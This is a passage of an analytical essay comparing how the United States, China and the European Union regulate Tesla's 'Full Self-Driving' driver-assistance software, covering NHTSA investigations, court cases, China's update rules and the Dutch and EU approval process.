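By December, NHTSA had 62 complaints. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla to judge for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also asked how many days and miles each car in an incident had used FSD, and whether the owner had bought it, subscribed to it or was on a free trial. It requested the same information for the whole fleet.

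With complete answers, NHTSA could compare new customers with experienced ones, which none of the published studies of FSD has done. Incidents per mile that rose with experience would suggest complacency, while a rate that was highest among people on free trials would suggest a lack of instruction. The comparison could still be misleading, because owners who dislike the system stop using it and complaints are an inconsistent measure of errors.

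### Glare, fog and dust

FSD detects the road only through cameras, and Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. Software is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a person in November 2023. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this step typically precedes a recall.

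By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA had learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

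Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and started developing an improved warning system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it. Tesla cites billions of miles of data in its arguments, but it told the agency that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes in fog and glare. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting.

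A customer can compensate for an error only if something reveals it. Drivers can see fog, but they can't tell how well the cameras are working in low sun, and a car that continues smoothly gives the impression that it is working well. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raised the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes had not known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. The agency also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what research supported the change.

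In the same letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each was accurate and whether it implied more ability than FSD has. Musk had written that FSD "can operate in all conditions." When an owner asked whether drivers could now text at the wheel, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He had also shared a video in which a driver made espresso with FSD on and leaned the seat back until the steering wheel was out of reach. NHTSA thus treated the company's publicity as part of the instructions to the supervising driver. This is sensible, because many customers probably see more of Musk's posts than of the owner's manual.

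Tesla's answers were due on August 12. Neither this investigation nor the one into traffic violations seems to have led to a recall by September, judging by a Reuters summary in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The audit of Tesla's late crash reports was also open when NHTSA upgraded the visibility case.

### Fewer warnings and calls for stricter monitoring

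Tesla can also change what it requires of the supervising driver without changing how the car drives. In August 2025 it announced that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention," and that it was moving toward fewer reminders. It was also planning to suggest FSD to drivers presumed to be drowsy. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla to explain how this was consistent with its manual, which required hands on the wheel and constant attention.

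Tesla's idea assigns the task of supervising to someone the car has just judged unfit for it, although a drowsy person who is going to drive anyway may be safer with the car steering. Topka also warned that the suggestion implied the car could drive safely without continuous monitoring. NHTSA intervened unusually early, asking about foreseeable risks before crashes had accumulated.

After investigating the two Ford crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. To close two gaps the crashes had exposed, the systems should warn drivers when many short glances away from the road add up over time, and should distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The Board also asked that cars automatically notify the manufacturer after a crash and keep standard records of what the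 automation was doing.

These are only recommendations, and the Board's earlier ones show how slowly they can take effect. In 2017 the Board asked NHTSA to make companies report crashes and miles driven with automation in a standard format. The Board closed that request in 2026 as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded," and NHTSA still does not require companies to report the mileage. The new recommendations on monitoring also cover only new cars, so they would not change most of the present FSD fleet.

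In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about the 43 videos of apparently sleeping or distracted Tesla drivers. In the letter, which does not oblige anyone to act, he asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well the safeguards work when the cabin camera is blocked or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat. More than two years earlier, NHTSA had tested Autopilot with the camera covered, with the discouraging result described above.

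### California's case over the names

Widen and Koopman argued in 2021 that if Tesla meant FSD to drive by itself, the testing rules applied, and if it did not, the advertising misled buyers. California's DMV pursued the advertising claim. Its case relied on the same sentence about trips with "no action required" that Widen and Koopman had used to argue that FSD was Level 4.

According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla began using the sentence in May 2021, and the department filed its accusations in November 2023. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, permanently staying the suspension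 of the manufacturing license and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot."

Tesla answered that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). This is a weak defense, because people misled by a product's name about the need to pay attention may never realize it, and those at risk include bystanders who aren't customers. But the lack of customer witnesses fits the interviews in which most Autopilot users roughly understood what their cars could do.

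Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name, which still includes the words "Full Self-Driving". It stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend either license (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla sold cars in the state throughout. Electrek (2026) observed that the end of Autopilot also pushed owners toward FSD, which requires a monthly subscription. If so, a case about overstated automation may have moved some drivers from a simpler system to one they must supervise in city driving.

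Buyers have had less success than the regulator. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reported that the court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether Tesla's claims were true. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider. If it refuses, few people are likely to sue alone over an option that cost several thousand dollars.

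### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed one bystander, 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, and seriously injured another, her boyfriend Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver, McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. The jurors accepted that a manufacturer can be liable for making a driver's failure more likely or more dangerous, even when the driver is mostly to blame. This comes close to Elish's view of shared responsibility, though it is one jury's judgment about one crash. Juries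 in two California trials in 2023 had sided with Tesla.

The trial court left the award in place and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). If the court based the limit on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, punitive damages would be capped at $129 million and the total would fall from $243 million to $172 million. If it used the victims' full losses, which the jury put at about $129 million, the $200 million in punitive damages would be well under the limit. The attorneys general also argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of makers of advanced driver assistance stalled in committee in March.

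### What the system caught, and when

In most of these cases, the correction came years after the first sign of the problem.

| Problem | First dated sign | Correction | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD rolling through stop signs | First release, October 2020 | Recall, February 2022 | 1 year 3 months |
| Autopilot drivers not watching the road | Fatal crash, May 2016 | Recall, December 2023 | 7 years 7 months |
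| FSD in glare, fog and dust | Fatal crash, November 2023 | No recall found by September 2026 | Over 2 years 9 months |
| Misleading product names | Advertising, May 2021 | "Autopilot" dropped, February 2026 | 4 years 9 months |
| Crash that killed Benavides Leon | April 2019 | Verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |

The delays partly reflect careful work. An agency that forced a recall after one crash would often be wrong, and some suspected defects turn out to be minor. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger to drivers (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). But it had opened the evaluation in 2022, and four years is a long time to reach that finding.

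The pace of these investigations suits hardware better than software. Tesla may replace FSD several times during one investigation, whereas a faulty brake part stays the same while engineers study it. The preliminary evaluation of FSD in poor visibility took 17 months, and the estimated number of cars involved grew from 2.4 million to 3.2 million. At the usage reported in April 2026, customers drive about 5 billion miles with FSD in six months, so even a modest delay exposes many people to a defect.

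Defenders of the American approach can argue that early release may bring large benefits if FSD prevents more crashes than it causes. They can add that regulators in 2020 would have struggled to write a useful test for software nobody had used, that many errors appear only in wide use, and that Tesla can repair nearly its whole fleet without a workshop visit. The prospect of a recall or a verdict also gives companies a reason to be careful before anyone orders them to be. These arguments are convincing for specific faults such as the rolling stops.

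They are much less convincing for failures of supervision. The remedy for these has to change what people do, and the one large attempt, the Autopilot recall, left NHTSA unsure that it had worked. It is also easy to attribute inattention in each crash to the driver, so evidence that a design encourages it builds up slowly. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

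The incentive to be careful may also be weaker than it looks. NHTSA can fine Tesla at most about $139 million for a related series of failures to answer its July 2026 letter, less than a single Florida jury awarded. Jury awards depend on a victim or family willing to spend years in court, and Tesla can settle the cases it expects to lose. A company that weighs these costs against the revenue from 1.74 million subscriptions has limited financial reason to delay a release until its customers can supervise it well.

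## China and Europe: approval before release

In China and the European Union, a carmaker needs official approval before it can sell a new model, so regulators as well as the company can delay a release. Authorities in both places have recently had to decide how far to apply this requirement to driver-assistance software that keeps changing after the sale.

Chinese carmakers had their own form of public beta. Li Auto and Xpeng, two electric carmakers, had invited thousands of users to test drives to help assess their technology, according to The Star's *China is reining in smart driving tech weeks after fatal crash*. On March 29, 2025, an SU7 made by the phone and car company Xiaomi crashed at high speed, killing three people. Its driver-assistance system had been on shortly before the crash. The car had alerted the driver, apparently for not holding the wheel, and later warned of obstacles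 ahead. The driver took control, but the car hit a concrete barrier seconds later.

These accounts give no indication that the driver was testing unfinished software, so a ban on customer tests would probably not have prevented the crash. But the crash drew attention to customer testing, which Chinese officials had already begun to restrict.

### China's notice on software updates

A month before the crash, on February 25, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and China's market regulator had issued a notice on cars with "combined driver assistance," the Chinese term for Level 2. The law firm CMS explains the notice in CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. Carmakers must add details of the driver assistance to the technical parameters they register for each model, and support claims about its performance with evidence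 such as test reports. What they must do before sending an update depends on what it changes:

| Type of update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the registered parameters unchanged | File the update with both agencies |
| Changes the registered parameters | Get a permit for the changed product, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Get a separate permit |
| Repairs a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

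These rules would slow a release cycle like Tesla's, but how much depends on how officials apply them. A retrained neural network can drive quite differently while the car's sensors and listed functions stay the same. If officials treat the updated car as an unchanged product, a filing is enough.

The carmaker must also tell owners what an update changes and get their confirmation before installing it. FSD testers had no such protection in October 2020, when they received a changed system with the old release notes.

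Carmakers have 48 hours to report an accident that happens while the system is in use, or 24 if someone is hurt or killed. Every quarter they must also report how many of their cars have the system, and how long and how far customers have driven with it in use. NHTSA does not require these figures. The Chinese reports go to the two agencies, so outside researchers can use them only if the agencies publish them.

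CMS points out that the notice contains no penalties of its own. Under the general recall rules, a company that keeps refusing to cooperate with a defect investigation faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). In severe cases it can lose its license.

### The April meeting and the "pioneer users"

On April 16, 2025, MIIT met nearly 60 industry representatives to discuss the notice. In a short published account of the meeting, translated in SMM's *MIIT* (2025), MIIT said in general terms that carmakers should test driver assistance fully, make its limits clear, avoid exaggerated advertising and keep customers informed. The account does not mention public beta tests.

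The stricter instructions come from unofficial sources. CarSifu's *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025), a Reuters report, drew on a transcript that one attendee confirmed. According to the transcript, carmakers could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in customers' cars without approval. The Star carried a Bloomberg report in which a person familiar with the discussions said officials also told carmakers not to hold test events with customers before a product was final.

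Minutes of the meeting also circulated online, and two people familiar with the meeting confirmed to Caixin that the minutes were genuine (*State reins in autonomous driving hype after deadly crash*, Caixin Global, 2025). *China bans autonomous driving beta tests remote parking and OTA updates* (2025) reported that carmakers could no longer have "pioneer users" try new features on public roads without official approval. VOI's *China Tightens Autonomous Car Rules Ahead Of Shanghai Auto Show* likewise described a total ban, but the rule it quoted requires tests with thousands of users to go through official channels.

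The accounts agree that companies may not run such tests on their own authority, but most allow for tests that officials approve, so the word "ban" in the headlines is too strong. The following Monday, MIIT said the meeting had clarified the February rules (Energy Connects, *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*). The published notice is the firmest legal basis for the policy, and the instruction about pioneer users is best understood as officials' explanation of how they meant to apply the notice.

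### Signs of compliance

Tesla's behavior is weak evidence that the April instructions worked, because the company had changed course before they were issued. It gave FSD a more modest Chinese name in March 2025 and suspended a planned month-long trial several days before the Xiaomi crash, according to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

More than a year and a half later, on December 4, 2026, Tesla began sending the software to some cars in China, where regulatory hurdles had delayed it, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The delay suggests that Chinese approval is a real obstacle. Musk had said the day before that he expected approval during December, so it is unclear whether this first release had full approval or was a limited test.

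In August 2026, four Chinese agencies began a one-year enforcement campaign that covers whether companies have tested driver assistance adequately, marketed it accurately, and kept the logs investigators need. In October, the same agencies proposed stricter requirements for testing software during development. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose author compiled it with the help of language models and consulted Chinese experts, describes both measures. Nobody seems to have published how many updates officials have refused or how many customer tests have stopped.

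### A mandatory standard for Level 2

China's main long-term measure is GB 47955-2026, a mandatory technical standard for carmakers. MIIT started work on it in 2024, so it was not simply a reaction to the Xiaomi crash. The ministry released a draft in September 2025 (Ge, *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, 2025). A later draft was open for comment for only a week in April 2026 (China Daily, *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems*, 2026). MIIT announced the final text on July 2, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

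The standard sets separate requirements for systems that stay in one lane, systems that can use several lanes, and systems that follow a route, the group FSD resembles. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* describes an assessment based on track tests, road trials and document review. The standard also covers data recording and the manufacturer's safety procedures. It will affect a large market, since 70 percent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 have combined driver assistance and more than 30 percent can follow a route.

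Unlike American law, the standard also covers customer preparation. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) lists requirements for manuals, user training and the way the car communicates with the driver. The training's benefit will depend on whether it includes practice with the system's limits, which looked more promising in experiments than explanation alone.

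### Type approval and UN Regulation 171

European countries use type approval, in which a public authority certifies a vehicle or system before anyone can sell it. The maker applies to one national authority, and the other EU countries normally accept the result.

For Level 2 systems, the main rules are in UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024. It requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, to warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, and to make the warnings more urgent if the driver ignores them. The manufacturer must explain the system's limits and the driver's duties, and must not describe the system in a misleading way. The manufacturer must also report safety-critical events to the approval authority and submit a report at least once a year.

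The regulation did not allow everything FSD does. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, existing rules let a system steer while the driver's hands are on the wheel, and allow hands-free driving on motorways. FSD allows hands-free driving on other roads too. It can also adapt its speed to other traffic when the speed limit is unclear. It needed some exemptions because it runs as a single network, while the rules were written for systems with separate functions.

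Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows the approval of technology that does not fit the existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval valid in its own country, and other governments may choose to recognize it. For approval across the EU, the European Commission needs the support of a committee of member states. At least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, must vote in favor.

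If the vote leads the Commission to authorize the exemption for Tesla's system, Article 40 requires it to have the general rules adapted to the new technology. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same provisions for Level 2 systems in Europe.

### What the Dutch authority tested

Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. In November 2025, RDW said it expected Tesla to show in February that FSD met the requirements, but it did not commit to that schedule. RDW granted provisional approval on April 10, 2026, five and a half years after the first American customers received the beta.

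RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it examined the system for more than 18 months. Its own testing included more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of driving with FSD in Europe, comparing test vehicles that had FSD with the newest Teslas that did not. RDW's data experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed its statistical analysis. After researchers criticized Tesla's public crash figures, RDW denied that the company had misled it, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

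This is much more scrutiny than FSD received before its American release. But 1.8 million kilometers is too short to establish a low crash rate directly. At the North American rate, newer Teslas driven by hand would average about 0.6 major crashes over this distance, and more often than not would have none. RDW's conclusion must therefore depend mainly on how the car behaved in tests and how well it monitored the driver.

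In April, RDW credited continuous, strict monitoring with making FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems." By June it had changed this to "at least as safe," which is easier to defend and closer to what Article 39 requires.

RDW has not published most of the evidence, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during the approval process. Outsiders know how much testing took place, but not how often the car made mistakes or how often the monitoring missed a distracted driver. A medical review board might also keep some trial documents confidential, but each participant would at least receive a description of the known risks.

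### Customers after the approval

RDW could test the car more easily than it could test the people who would buy it. Tesla's European test drivers were trained employees, and neither test runs nor engineering drives can show how an ordinary buyer will behave after six months of rarely having to intervene. That behavior is especially important because the driver's monitoring and intervention are the system's "primary means of risk management," according to a specialist at Traficom.

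Traficom raised another problem in June. To take back the steering from FSD, a driver first has to move their hands to the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the traffic. The agency was particularly concerned about sudden mistakes at higher speeds and on slippery roads. It also noted that Tesla describes the system as an early access feature that drivers must use with particular caution. The public beta therefore continues in Europe with a product that Tesla still presents as unfinished, although an authority approved it before release.

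RDW temporarily increased Tesla's reporting from once a year to once a month to monitor what happens on the road. It can investigate Tesla or impose measures on it if it finds a problem in the data. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents," according to RDW.

How impressive that is depends on what "relevant" means. At FSD's North American rate of about 0.2 major crashes per million miles, there would be about three over that distance on average, and the chance of none would be about one in twenty. Dutch roads may be safer, the European version may be better, or RDW may have left out crashes in which another driver was at fault. Without a definition and a list of crashes, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

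### The case against the approval

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that campaigns for road safety, has been the most detailed critic. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* argues that people become worse at supervising a system as it seems more capable, and that driver monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. ETSC is applying Bainbridge's irony to European law, and the evidence from laboratories and ordinary drivers mostly supports its argument.

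ETSC also sent RDW nine questions, attached to *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). ETSC asked how the car decides that a driver's hands are "available," and what the car does if the driver is holding a phone. The fatal Ford crash in Philadelphia makes this a reasonable question. ETSC also asked how RDW had assessed overreliance over days, weeks and months, and whether RDW had considered NHTSA's investigations of red-light violations and poor visibility.

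RDW responds to the American evidence by saying that the European software has different functions, so the two versions are not comparable. ETSC accepts that they differ but still considers the American findings relevant. If the versions are too different for American investigations to count against FSD in Europe, Tesla's American crash statistics can't count for much in its favor either. RDW has a stronger case when it cites its own tests and European data.

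ETSC's other complaint is that the committee of member states meets in private and road-safety groups have no formal way to take part, although the committee's decision could change the rules for every carmaker. ETSC asked the Commission to hold public discussions before any vote. It also points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate crashes involving these systems.

However, the committee consists of representatives of national governments, so it comes closer than anything that preceded the American release to meeting van de Poel's condition that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment. It does less well on his condition that people exposed to an experiment have some influence over it.

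### Changes before the EU vote

Governments that had doubts about FSD used their votes to get changes. The most controversial feature let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. Tesla argued that the car sometimes misread the limit and that driving exactly at the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom acknowledged this reasoning but noted that the setting also let drivers speed deliberately.

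In October 2026, Germany said it would support EU-wide approval of Tesla's FSD with a speed margin of at most 10 percent above the limit (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). On November 3, RDW announced that it had approved cutting the margin from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). The setting also resets to zero whenever the car starts (凤凰网, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026).

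On city streets with a 50 km/h limit, the change lowers the highest speed a driver can choose from 75 to 55 km/h. If a supervisor reacts one second late, the car now travels 15 meters in that second instead of 21. A car moving at 75 km/h would also hit a pedestrian with almost twice as much energy as one moving at 55 km/h.

Tesla also dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. By October 10, its European websites called the system "Tesla Assisted Driving," according to Nieuws.nl's *Tesla wijzigt naam rijassistent na kritiek* (2026). California's regulator had contested Tesla's product names for years but left "Full Self-Driving" in use. European governments had more leverage because Tesla needed their consent to sell the system. RDW had approved FSD under its old name, so the pressure seems to have come mainly from other governments.

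Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that further changes require drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h and make attention warnings appear earlier. A letter from the Commission nevertheless indicated that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. The changes so far address how fast the car may go, what customers call it and when it warns them, but none requires customers to practice taking over.

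Two committee meetings passed without a vote. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the next meeting had moved from December 1 to December 15, 2026, when the committee could vote. About a dozen countries have already approved Tesla's system nationally. They include Finland, which recognized the Dutch approval on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). France, once one of the strongest critics, announced on December 4 that it would vote in favor. It had asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and respond promptly to drivers' feedback.

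Germany and France bring the number of supporters close to the required 15, assuming every country that has approved the system also votes for it. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months, according to Jakobi. A disadvantage of allowing national approvals before the joint decision is that governments may be reluctant to vote no, because tens of thousands of customers would then lose a function they had been using.

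### Why the EU AI Act does little for car owners

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains rules that would suit a public beta well. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions must submit a test plan and get the national authority's approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people with suitable training and authority must oversee it, and they must be able to reverse or disregard what the system does. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent before the test and lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

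The Act also regulates human oversight after testing. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, resist relying on them too much, and stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The American release of FSD would not have met most of these requirements.

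The testing rules in Article 60 of the EU AI Act do not apply to FSD, because they cover a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, credit and policing. The Act leaves cars to the type-approval rules and requires only that the Commission take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 14, on the design of oversight, but not the articles on informed consent or trained overseers. Europe may therefore require future cars to be easier to supervise without requiring their owners to learn how to supervise them.

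Even if the Act covered cars fully, Article 26 would not help much. Its duties do not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a taxi company would have to choose competent supervisors but a family would not. Coding agents are outside the list unless someone uses them for one of the sensitive purposes, so these articles usually do not protect customers who approve an agent's commands either.

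The Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply in August 2026, and its rules for AI in regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A postponement would make little difference to Tesla's customers, because the type-approval rules govern their cars.

### Who must show what, and when

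| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The maker certifies its own car, and no federal standard tests how Level 2 software drives | The maker needs a permit, and from 2027 must meet the Level 2 standard | The maker must satisfy an authority that also runs its own tests |
| Before an update | No approval | A filing, or a permit if registered parameters change | The authority checks that the approval still covers the system |
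| Reports after release | Serious crashes, within five days of learning of them | Accidents within 48 or 24 hours, and use of the system every quarter | Safety data yearly, but monthly for Tesla's system |
| Customers as testers | Allowed at Level 2 | Reportedly only with official approval | Possible once the system itself has approval |

In the United States, NHTSA has to find evidence of a defect while customers are already using the system. In Europe, Tesla had to produce evidence of safety first, and governments could demand changes while it waited. That explains why the speed margin and the name changed within months of the Dutch approval, whereas comparable American disputes lasted for years.

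If FSD prevents more crashes than it causes, prior approval kept that benefit from European drivers for more than five years, but they also avoided the early versions that ran stop signs and braked without reason. Europe also benefited from the American approach, because American customers had driven billions of miles with FSD and exposed many of its errors by the time RDW approved it. If every country had waited for a mature system, Tesla would have had to find those errors another way, probably with more paid drivers and a slower expansion.

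None of the three systems seems to require a company to show, before release, how well ordinary buyers supervise the car after months of reliable driving. RDW is well placed to find out because it already receives monthly data from Tesla. It could ask for data on attention warnings, late takeovers and crashes, broken down by how long each customer has used the system. If it published the results, it would also answer ETSC's question about overreliance.
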